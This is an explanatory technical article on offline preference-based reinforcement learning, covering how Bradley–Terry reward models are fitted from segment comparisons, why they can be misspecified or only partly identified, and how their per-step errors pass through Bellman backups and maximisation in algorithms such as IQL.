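# How errors in a learned reward model affect value estimates in offline preference learning

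## Learning values from recorded preferences

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, such as the controller of a robot arm, from recordings of past behaviour and human judgements about which of two recordings shows better behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives every action a numerical score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. The preference-based method instead estimates the reward function from the human judgements, then uses it to estimate each action's long-term value. The estimated reward is never exactly right, and how much its errors distort the long-term values depends on details of the standard method.

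### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. For a robot arm opening a drawer, the state might be the positions of the arm's joints and the drawer handle, and the action might be a command to the motors. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a possibly random rule for choosing actions, and running it produces a trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots)$.

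The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Some authors end every episode after a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$, and add the rewards. Others set no fixed end and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) uses both conventions, with a horizon in its theorems and a discount in its experiments.

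A value function gives the expected return from a given point onwards. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards; $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of being in $s$ and following $\pi$ from the start:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

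The Bellman equation ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

With a finite horizon $H$, there is no discount factor $\gamma$, each function has a step index, and the value after step $H$ is zero. For an optimal policy, $V^\pi(s')$ becomes $\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$, the value of the best next action.

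This equation allows an algorithm to learn long-run values from single steps. If moving the gripper towards the handle earns 0.2, the next state has an estimated value of 5, and $\gamma=0.9$, the new estimate for the move is $0.2+0.9\times5=4.7$. This update is called a Bellman backup. Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes many such updates from recorded steps. For each step, it compares $Q(s,a)$ with a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and adjusts $Q$ to shrink the squared gap, called the TD loss. Because the target also contains an estimate, a reward at the end of a task affects the values at its beginning only through a chain of these updates.

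### Learning from a fixed dataset

In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts while it learns, which tends to correct mistaken value estimates. If $Q$ is too high for some action, the policy takes that action, receives less reward than estimated, and later updates lower the estimate. Offline learning lacks this correction because the algorithm trains on a static dataset of transitions collected by an earlier policy, called the behaviour policy, and the new policy acts in the environment only after training ends. Offline learning is usually chosen because acting in the environment during training would be expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where trying a partly trained policy on patients would be unacceptable.

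To outperform the recorded behaviour, a policy must at some point depart from it. The algorithm therefore has to estimate the outcome of a course of action that is not in the data, and it cannot collect new data to check the estimate. Levine and colleagues call these estimates counterfactual queries. They attribute the difficulty to distributional shift, in which a function is fitted on one distribution of states and actions and the new policy then applies it on another.

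An older result on imitation learning shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a dataset gives the correct action at every recorded state, and a policy trained on it errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on states like those recorded. Over $H$ steps, the best available guarantee is of order $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes, because one mistake can carry the policy into states unlike any in the data, where nothing limits its further errors. If the policy could visit new states and obtain correct labels there, the guarantee would improve to order $H\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, and ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps, and the second is 1 mistake.

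How well an offline method can perform depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded states and actions represent those that another policy would produce. If the arm pushes against the drawer in every recording, the data contain nothing about the value of pulling it. A crude measure of coverage is how often the new policy would visit a state–action pair divided by how often that pair appears in the data. A pair that makes up 10 per cent of the policy's steps and 0.1 per cent of the data has a ratio of 100. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer coefficient, which compares the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation under the two distributions and never exceeds the largest of those ratios. When the coefficient is small, a value function that fits the data well also fits well on the states and actions the new policy visits.

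### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled preference learning up to large neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. Each clip showed a segment, a fixed-length piece of a trajectory. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and in some domains people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score.

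A statistical model must connect these answers to a reward. Nearly all work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It sets the probability that a person prefers segment $\tau^1$ to segment $\tau^0$ to a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of the difference between their returns:

$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^0)=\sigma\big(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad r(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t).$$

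If one clip has a return of 6 and the other a return of 5, the model predicts that people will choose the better clip 73 per cent of the time. The figure is 95 per cent when the gap is 3 and 50 per cent when the returns are equal. Returns of 106 and 105 also give 73 per cent, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero.

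Fitting the reward model $\hat r$ is then an ordinary problem of maximum likelihood. Let $y_m=1$ if the person preferred $\tau^{m,1}$ in the $m$-th of $M$ pairs, and $y_m=0$ otherwise. Training minimises

$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\sigma\Big((2y_m-1)\big(\hat r(\tau^{m,1})-\hat r(\tau^{m,0})\big)\Big).$$

The factor $2y_m-1$ only flips the sign, so that the bracket is always the return of the chosen clip minus the return of the rejected one. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if $\hat r$ puts the chosen clip ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts that clip behind by 1. The formula predicts very few mistakes when the gap is large, about one in 22,000 answers at a gap of 10. People do make mistakes even then, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random.

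Their system was online, so the policy kept producing new clips, people kept judging them, and the reward model kept changing in response. They found that these continuing judgements stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The offline version loses this correction as well as the other one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setting, which has a fixed body of trajectories without rewards and a fixed set of labels on some pairs of segments from those trajectories. There are few labels in this setting. Kang and Oh use 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments, and they compute the labels from each segment's true return, so the labels don't even contain human inconsistency.

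### From a reward model to a policy

The usual method first learns a reward, then runs an offline algorithm as though that reward were the real one. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists relabelling as a separate step between these two stages. In this step, the trained $\hat r$ assigns a reward to every transition in the dataset, including those in segments that nobody compared, so a recorded $(s,a,s')$ becomes $(s,a,\hat r(s,a),s')$. The most common reward model scores each state–action pair by itself. Newer ones, such as the one proposed in *PrefMoE*, use a window of recent steps but still output one reward per step. The reward stage takes little time. Kang and Oh fit a reward model to 1,000 comparisons in under a minute, while learning the values and the policy took more than two hours with every algorithm they tried.

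The second stage commonly uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. IQL addresses a problem with the plain TD target, $r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which takes the maximum over all actions, including many that never appear in the data for state $s'$. For those actions, $Q$ is an extrapolation, and taking the maximum favours overestimates. Using only the next action recorded in the data avoids this, but it gives the value of the behaviour policy, including its mediocre actions.

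IQL keeps to recorded actions and still aims at the better ones. It does so by fitting $V$ with an expectile, a kind of lopsided average. The level of the expectile is a number between 0 and 1, written $\alpha$ here because $\tau$ already stands for a trajectory (Kostrikov and colleagues write $\tau$). $V$ minimises

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\alpha-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

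where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Errors where $Q$ lies above $V$ carry weight $\alpha$, and errors where it lies below carry weight $1-\alpha$. Take a state in which the data contain two actions equally often, one worth 0 and the other worth 10. At $\alpha=0.5$ the loss is the ordinary squared error and $V$ is the mean, 5. At $\alpha=0.7$ it is 7, at $\alpha=0.9$ it is 9, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches 10. Kostrikov and colleagues prove the general statement for exact solutions of the losses: in the limit, $V$ equals the value of the best action that the data support. Values of $\alpha$ near 1 make the optimisation harder, so they used 0.7 for simulated walking robots and 0.9 for mazes.

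$Q$ then follows from a TD loss in which $V$ supplies the estimate for the next state:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

This loss is symmetric because an expectile loss here would also favour transitions in which a poor action happened to lead to a good state, and would attribute the good outcome to the action. Training alternates between the two losses. The preference-based pipeline differs from the original algorithm only in replacing the true reward in $L_Q$ with $\hat r$.

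The last step uses these values to train the policy. The difference $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the reference value of its state. IQL trains the policy by advantage-weighted regression, in which the policy imitates the recorded actions, each weighted by $\exp\big(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)$. With $\beta=3$, an action whose advantage is 0.5 receives a weight of about 4.5, and one whose advantage is $-0.5$ receives about 0.22. At $\beta=0$ all recorded actions have equal weight, and a large $\beta$ concentrates the policy on the actions with the highest estimated value. Like the value losses, this step never evaluates an action outside the dataset.

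Passing values back step by step helps mainly when no single recording shows the whole task done well. The algorithm can then join the good beginning of one trajectory to the good end of another, a process called stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on six maze tasks with few or no near-optimal recordings. IQL, which passes values back in this way, reached a total score of 378, against 125 for a method that estimates only the value of the behaviour policy and improves on that policy once. On nine walking and running tasks, where good recordings are plentiful, the totals were nearly equal, at 692 and 685.

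Those experiments used the benchmark's own rewards. IQL guards against erroneous values for unseen actions, but it has no comparable guard against erroneous rewards for actions in the data, because $L_Q$ uses $\hat r(s,a)$ without correction at every step.

### Judgements on segments, updates on steps

The annotators compared segments rather than judging individual steps, so the likelihood loss depends on $\hat r$ only through the difference between two sums of predicted rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the general point that preferences determine a reward only through differences in return. Kang and Oh stress that the standard statistical guarantee for $\hat r$ likewise bounds the average squared error in return differences, over pairs of trajectories drawn from the same distribution as the data, not the error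 at each state or transition.

Two reward models can give a segment the same return but lead to different value estimates. Suppose a 25-step segment ends with the drawer opening, and one model gives 1 to the final step and 0 to the rest, while another gives 0.04 to every step. Both give the segment a return of 1, so comparisons involving this segment cannot distinguish the models by its return, although comparisons of other segments might. Their TD targets differ at every step. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that stays forever in the states before the opening has a discounted return of 4 under the second model and 0 under the first.

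Kang and Oh hypothesize that Bellman backups can amplify errors of this sort, which would explain their results. They replace the TD loss with the value alignment loss, which is defined on whole trajectories. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* instead keeps a conventional actor–critic method, which trains a policy and a value function in alternation, and changes only the loss that fits the reward. Which choice is better depends on how the learned values change when segment totals are nearly right but the step rewards inside them are wrong.

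## How a learned reward model can be wrong

The reward error at a step is $\hat r(s,a)-r^*(s,a)$, the learned reward minus the true one. It can have several unrelated causes, and collecting more labels fixes only some of them.

### Five sources of error

The most obvious cause of error is too few comparisons. Each answer is a choice between two segments, so 500 answers carry at most 500 bits of information, and many reward functions fit them about equally well. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists limited feedback among the reasons why step rewards are hard to learn, along with the approximation errors of neural networks and the problem of credit assignment, which means dividing the credit for a segment among its steps.

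Labels are also noisy. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some mistakes, and these average out as labels accumulate. Mistakes that the model doesn't allow for distort its estimates, and more labels make those estimates more precise without correcting them. Suppose one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the fitted model doesn't include this. If the true returns of two segments differ by 5, people choose the better one 94.4 per cent of the time instead of 99.3, and the gap that best fits those answers is 2.8. A true gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.89.

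The reward class, meaning the set of functions that training can choose from, may not contain $r^*$. For example, a model that scores each state-action pair separately cannot give opening the drawer a lower reward after a cup has been knocked over, unless the state records the fallen cup. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual kinds of network model preferences inadequately, and that learning step rewards indirectly, through segment totals, is unstable. As evidence, it reports that policies did better with rewards from a diffusion model. That doesn't show that the improvement came from changing the reward class, because the method also changes the training objective.

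The preference model can also be wrong, since people may not judge a segment by its summed reward. Even a reward model that fits every comparison has to extrapolate when the relabelling step uses it to assign rewards to segments unlike any that people compared. Tu and colleagues consider such failures common when the rewards for a large dataset are learned from a much smaller set of comparisons.

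In the strict sense, misspecification means that no setting of the assumed model matches the truth. This covers only an inadequate reward class and a wrong preference model, including noise that the model does not allow for. Some papers use the word for any reward error, but the strict sense is more useful because it identifies the cases where unlimited labels still leave wrong predictions for the pairs that people compared.

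### What maximum likelihood converges to

A well-specified model with unlimited labels recovers the true preference probability for every pair that people compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what happens otherwise. Let $p^*$ be the actual probability that people choose $\tau^1$ over $\tau^0$, let $\widetilde P$ be the distribution of the pairs they compare, and let $\mathcal R$ be the reward class. Apart from constants, the likelihood loss is an average mismatch between actual and predicted probabilities, so the fit converges to

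$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\tau^0,\tau^1)\sim\widetilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0))\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly one probability distribution predicts answers drawn from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Each pair's term is weighted by how often the pair appears. If no reward function in the class makes every term zero, the fit depends on which pairs were shown.

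Even the ranking can depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose people choose segment A over B 55 per cent of the time, A over C 55 per cent, and B over C 90 per cent. No reward function can produce these figures under Bradley–Terry, because if A leads B slightly and B leads C by a lot, A must lead C by even more. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that people choose B over A 59 per cent of the time, but they do so only 45 per cent of the time. If the pair A–B appears ten times as often as each of the others, the fitted model ranks A first.

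*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) constructs a reversal of this kind with three items. It also proves that when all the choices are close to even, the fit amounts to a weighted least-squares approximation that discards every cyclic part of the preferences. Preferences are cyclic when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that the average can be cyclic even when each person is consistent. For example, three annotators who rank the segments ABC, BCA and CAB favour A over B, B over C and C over A by two to one each time, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three segments the same return.

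A reward class that cannot represent the true reward has a similar effect, even if the preference model is right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and so can represent only some rewards. The reward DPO learns depends on how many labels each pair has, and it can reverse a preference. DPO can also produce a policy with a lower average reward than its starting policy, though the paper rules this out for methods that fit a separate reward model first.

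### Return or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(\tau^1\succ\tau^0)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau^0)-\mathrm{regret}(\tau^1)\big).$$

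Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under an optimal policy. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel and the regret becomes $V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(r(\tau)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$. Regret therefore depends on the segment's start and end states as well as its rewards, while return depends only on the rewards.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment moves towards the goal and another moves away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the return-based model predicts an even split. The segment that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4, so the regret-based model predicts that 98 per cent of answers will favour the first. *SP3O* (2026) similarly argues that if two segments have the same average distance to a goal, an evaluator would favour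 the one that is getting closer.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to steer a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties for each move. Participants first learned the rules, with the rewards described as dollars, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. Knox and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for return, against 0.69 for guessing. Both models used the true reward, apart from its scale, so the difference comes from the preference model and not from reward learning. Neither model predicted people well, as the losses correspond to a typical probability of roughly 57 per cent for regret and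 54 per cent for return for the answer a person actually gave.

Policies trained on these answers were near-optimal under both models when there were plenty of labels, and more often under regret when there were few. The return-based model reached that level only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected solely for that model. Without that batch, it did worse than random moves. These results come from one small task with participants who knew its rules, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also acknowledges that return remains attractive because it makes reward learning simpler.

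### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even with a correct preference model and unlimited labels, several reward functions may fit equally well. The reward is then only partially identifiable.

Suppose one reward model assigns rewards of 2 and 0 to the two steps of a segment, and another assigns 1 and 1. Both totals are 2, so comparing the whole segment with others cannot distinguish the models, however many times it is done. A comparison that included only the first step could, but the data may contain none. In general, shifting reward between steps that always occur together in the compared segments does not change the predicted preferences. Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change them either when the compared segments have equal length, because the constant cancels.

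How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on which comparisons people make. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves results for two extremes. If people compare all possible trajectory fragments, down to single steps, and their noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, their answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. If they compare only whole trajectories from the starting states, their answers still allow reward to be shifted between steps in the systematic way that the next subsection describes.

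Fixed-length segments lie between these extremes, and Skalse and colleagues leave limits on length to future work. A short calculation suggests that overlapping segments greatly restrict the possible reward errors. If unlimited comparisons cover every 25-step window of one long recording, the reward errors must have the same sum in every window. Moving the window forward by one step removes one error and adds the error 25 steps later, so those two errors must be equal. The remaining errors therefore repeat every 25 steps. A few hundred labels are far fewer than this calculation assumes.

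These results depend on the labels being noisy. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is worth 11 and the worse one if it is worth 9. People who always prefer the higher-valued outcome rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so their answers cannot show which action is better. Noisy answers can show this, because people choose the prize over the safe outcome slightly more often when it is worth 11. Labels computed directly from true returns, like those in Kang and Oh's experiments, lack this information. They also don't determine the scale of the reward, because once a model ranks every labelled pair correctly, scaling up its rewards always lowers the loss.

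### Which errors change the best policy

Some errors are harmless if the aim is only to find the best policy. Doubling every reward changes nothing. Nor does potential-based shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with $\Phi=0$ at terminal states, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state, which no action can affect. For example, with no discount, let $\Phi$ be −1 at the state between two steps and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then turns the rewards (2, 0) into (1, 1), because the first step earns $2-1=1$ and the second earns $0+1=1$. If all trajectories start from the same state, comparing whole trajectories cannot reveal this change. Comparing shorter segments sometimes can, because the added terms sum to the difference in $\Phi$ between the segment's last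 state and its first.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because it changes every return by the same amount. It is also harmless in a task that never ends. At $\gamma=0.99$, for example, an extra 0.1 per step adds 10 to every value. But when episodes can end early, a constant can change which policy is best. Suppose the reward is −1 per step and the goal is five steps away. Going straight to the goal returns −5, and wandering for 100 steps returns −100. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to 5 and 100, so the best policy now avoids the goal. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the return-based model performed catastrophically until they added a stopgap correction. They suggest this weakness may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

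Shaping also explains what happens when people judge by regret but the reward model assumes return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that the fitted reward model then estimates the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. In an undiscounted task, this is the true reward after shaping with $\Phi=V^*$. An exact estimate would therefore leave the best policies unchanged, even though the preference model is wrong. In every state, the best action would have a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward.

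When an estimated advantage is used as a reward, an error can give the best action in some state a reward other than 0. The harm this causes depends on loops, which are segments that return to the state where they began. If four states form a loop and each step around it gets a reward of 0.1, every lap earns 0.4, and without a discount the agent does better by circling forever than by finishing the task. Knox and colleagues conclude that treating the advantage as a reward can work decently under certain conditions, but that choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage is simpler and better.

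Moving reward between steps changes the best policy when the amount moved depends on which actions occur together in the data rather than on the state. For example, a robot arm can reach a drawer handle from the left or from above, and then pull or twist it. In the recordings, the arm always pulls after approaching from the left and always twists after approaching from above. The true rewards are 2 for either approach, 0 for a pull and 0.5 for a twist. A reward model gives 1 for the left approach, 2 for the approach from above, 1 for a pull and 0.5 for a twist.

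| Path | In the data | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, pull | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Above, twist | yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Left, twist | no | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Above, pull | no | 2 | 3 |

The learned returns are exact for both recorded paths, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. But the learned rewards rank an unrecorded path highest, a pull after an approach from above, which is actually worse than one of the recordings. An algorithm that stitches recordings together will find this path because of its false return of 3. Shaping would have lowered the rewards for both approaches by 1 and raised those for both ways of opening by 1, leaving the four paths correctly ranked. Tu and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a small example in which they assume that the model gives one transition a reward of 3 instead of 2.

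### The standard estimation bound

When the preference model and the reward class are both right, theory limits the remaining error. Kang and Oh use the standard result for maximum likelihood, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)-r^*(\tau^0)+r^*(\tau^1)\big)^2\Big]\ \lesssim\ \frac{\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}.$$

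The left side is the expected squared error in the difference between two returns, for two trajectories drawn independently from the behaviour policy $\mu$. The sign $\lesssim$ means that a constant factor is omitted. $M$ is the number of labelled pairs, and quadrupling it halves the typical error. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of functions in the reward class. For a neural network, which can represent infinitely many functions, this count is replaced with a measure of how varied the functions are. $\delta$ is the probability that the data are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

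The remaining symbol, $\kappa$, reflects how little we can learn from people's answers when one segment is much better. It is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of a trajectory's return. If almost everyone chooses the better segment, a change in the gap hardly changes the answers, so the slope is small and $\kappa$ is large. $\kappa$ is about 5 for $R_{\max}=1$, 150 for $R_{\max}=5$ and 22,000 for $R_{\max}=10$. If we ignore the constant factor, the bound with 1,000 labels, a million candidate functions and $\delta=0.05$ is 0.43 for $R_{\max}=1$. For $R_{\max}=5$ it is 380, only slightly below 400, the largest possible squared error.

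The bound assumes that $r^*$ is in the reward class and that the labels follow the assumed preference model, so it accounts for error from too few comparisons and from the expected kind of label noise, but not from misspecification. It also limits only the average error over pairs like those in the data, so it constrains the error on unusual segments only weakly. For example, the average squared error can be 0.01 even if it is 10 on a thousandth of the pairs.

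It also does not directly limit the error at any single step, because errors along a trajectory can cancel before the squaring. If $\hat r$ is 4 too high at one step and 4 too low at another step that always accompanies it, the two errors contribute zero. A constant error at every step also contributes zero when the trajectories have equal length.

Making good decisions from accurate totals requires further assumptions and more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves a lower bound for the related case in which each trajectory has one noisy label for its return. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy can require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, a factor of $H$ more than learning from step rewards. This holds even with deterministic transitions and only two actions, so the extra factor of $H$ comes from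 combining all the step rewards into one number.

### Measured errors in step rewards

Evidence on how far learned step rewards differ from the true rewards is mostly indirect. When Tu and colleagues used trained reward models to label a dataset, different state–action pairs received only slightly different rewards. A model can predict choices between whole segments well without large differences between steps. It gives a 95 per cent probability that people will choose one 25-step segment over another when their returns differ by about 3, or 0.12 per step on average. Normalising the rewards enlarges the differences, but Tu and colleagues warn that it also enlarges the uncertainty and makes the value estimates less accurate. To address this, they normalise the outputs of several reward models separately and then average the results.

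*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of a learned model more directly. Its model estimates advantages instead of rewards, but it also learns from segment totals. *PAWS* reports that the model's predictions were substantially better for whole segments than for single steps. The labels came from a program with access to quantities such as the true rewards, so careless or inconsistent annotators cannot explain the weakness at single steps.

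## How reward errors pass through temporal-difference updates

Kang and Oh hypothesize that Bellman backups can amplify errors in the reward model. Other papers are less tentative. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *STAR* that errors in the estimated reward combine with overestimated values to make learning unstable. "Amplify" could mean that errors add up over many steps, multiply from one step to the next, or push the estimates in one direction. The effect depends on how the algorithm picks the next action, how it represents values and which data it uses, so it helps to start with a case where none of these factors causes trouble.

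### A fixed policy with exact backups

Suppose that the policy $\pi$ never changes, that the transition probabilities are known, and that the value function stores a separate number for every state and action. Let $e(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-r^*(s,a)$ be the reward error, and let $D(s,a)$ be the policy's value under the learned reward minus its value under the true one. Both values satisfy the Bellman equation with the same transitions. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

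$$D(s,a)=e(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[D(s',a')\big].$$

This is again a Bellman equation, with the reward error in place of the reward. Substituting it into itself repeatedly gives

$$D(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The value error is the discounted sum of the reward errors along the policy's path. If no reward error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, the value error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $H\varepsilon$ over $H$ undiscounted steps. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the first bound is 5.

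The error grows a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 5, but the values grow by the same factor. A policy that earns a true reward of 1 per step has a value of 100, so a 5 per cent error in every reward becomes a 5 per cent error in the value. The absolute size of the error still matters, because the choice between two actions depends on the difference between their values, which may be small. If one action is better by 0.5, an error of 5 that affects only one of them can reverse the order.

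The value error reaches 5 only if every reward error has the same sign. If the errors alternate between 0.05 and −0.05, the value error is only 0.025. If they are independent along the path, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the value error has a standard deviation of 0.35.

Reward errors that cancel in a segment's return still leave errors in the value function. Suppose the reward model is 4 too high at the first step of a 25-step segment, 4 too low at the last, and correct elsewhere, and the policy always follows this path. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value at the first step is 0.86 too high because the later error is discounted, and the values at the remaining steps are 3.2 to 4 too low.

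*RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, proves a version of the limit for average errors. If the reward error has average size $\delta$ over the states and actions that the policy encounters, the error in $Q$ has average size at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The proof assumes that the next state has the same distribution as the current one. This holds once the policy has reached a steady state, but not in general for episodes that begin from a fixed starting state. The limit is also harder to apply in offline learning, because $\delta$ is an average over the new policy's states, while the comparisons constrain the reward only on recorded segments.

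*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) uses an exact formula for the error in a policy's overall value to study learned simulators of an environment. When the simulated transitions are correct, this error is the average reward error, weighted by how much discounted time the policy spends in each state and action, divided by $1-\gamma$. The error in comparing two policies is the difference between their errors, so a constant reward error cancels out, however large it is.

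Ariq and Ahmad also measured how well policies can be ranked when their predicted returns are inaccurate. For each of two simulated robots, they trained 45 policies and predicted their returns over 500 steps with a learned simulator. On a walking task, the true returns ranged from 24 to 171 and the predicted ones from 25 to 137, but the two rankings still had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). On a running task, the correlation was 0.96. These tests are only indirect evidence about reward error, because a learned simulator can also predict the wrong transitions.

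### Taking the maximum

Q-learning computes its target from the highest estimated value among the next actions, rather than from the actions a fixed policy would choose. The highest estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

An example is a 25-step task with no discount and four equally good actions in every state, where the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If a policy ignores the estimates when choosing actions, these errors mostly cancel, and its value error averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the update instead takes the maximum over actions, it adds about 0.10 at every step, because the largest of four such errors averages 0.10. The estimated value at the start of the task is then about 2.6 too high on average.

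This effect does not require normal or independent errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a lower bound for a state in which all $m$ actions have the same true value and the estimates' errors sum to zero but are not all zero. If the average squared error is $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For four actions and $C=0.01$, that is 0.058. The bound holds for errors from any source, so it applies to errors that enter through the reward.

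With maximisation, the error in the optimal values is still at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because the maximum of several estimates differs from the true maximum by no more than the largest error among those estimates. However, maximisation moves the typical error closer to this limit.

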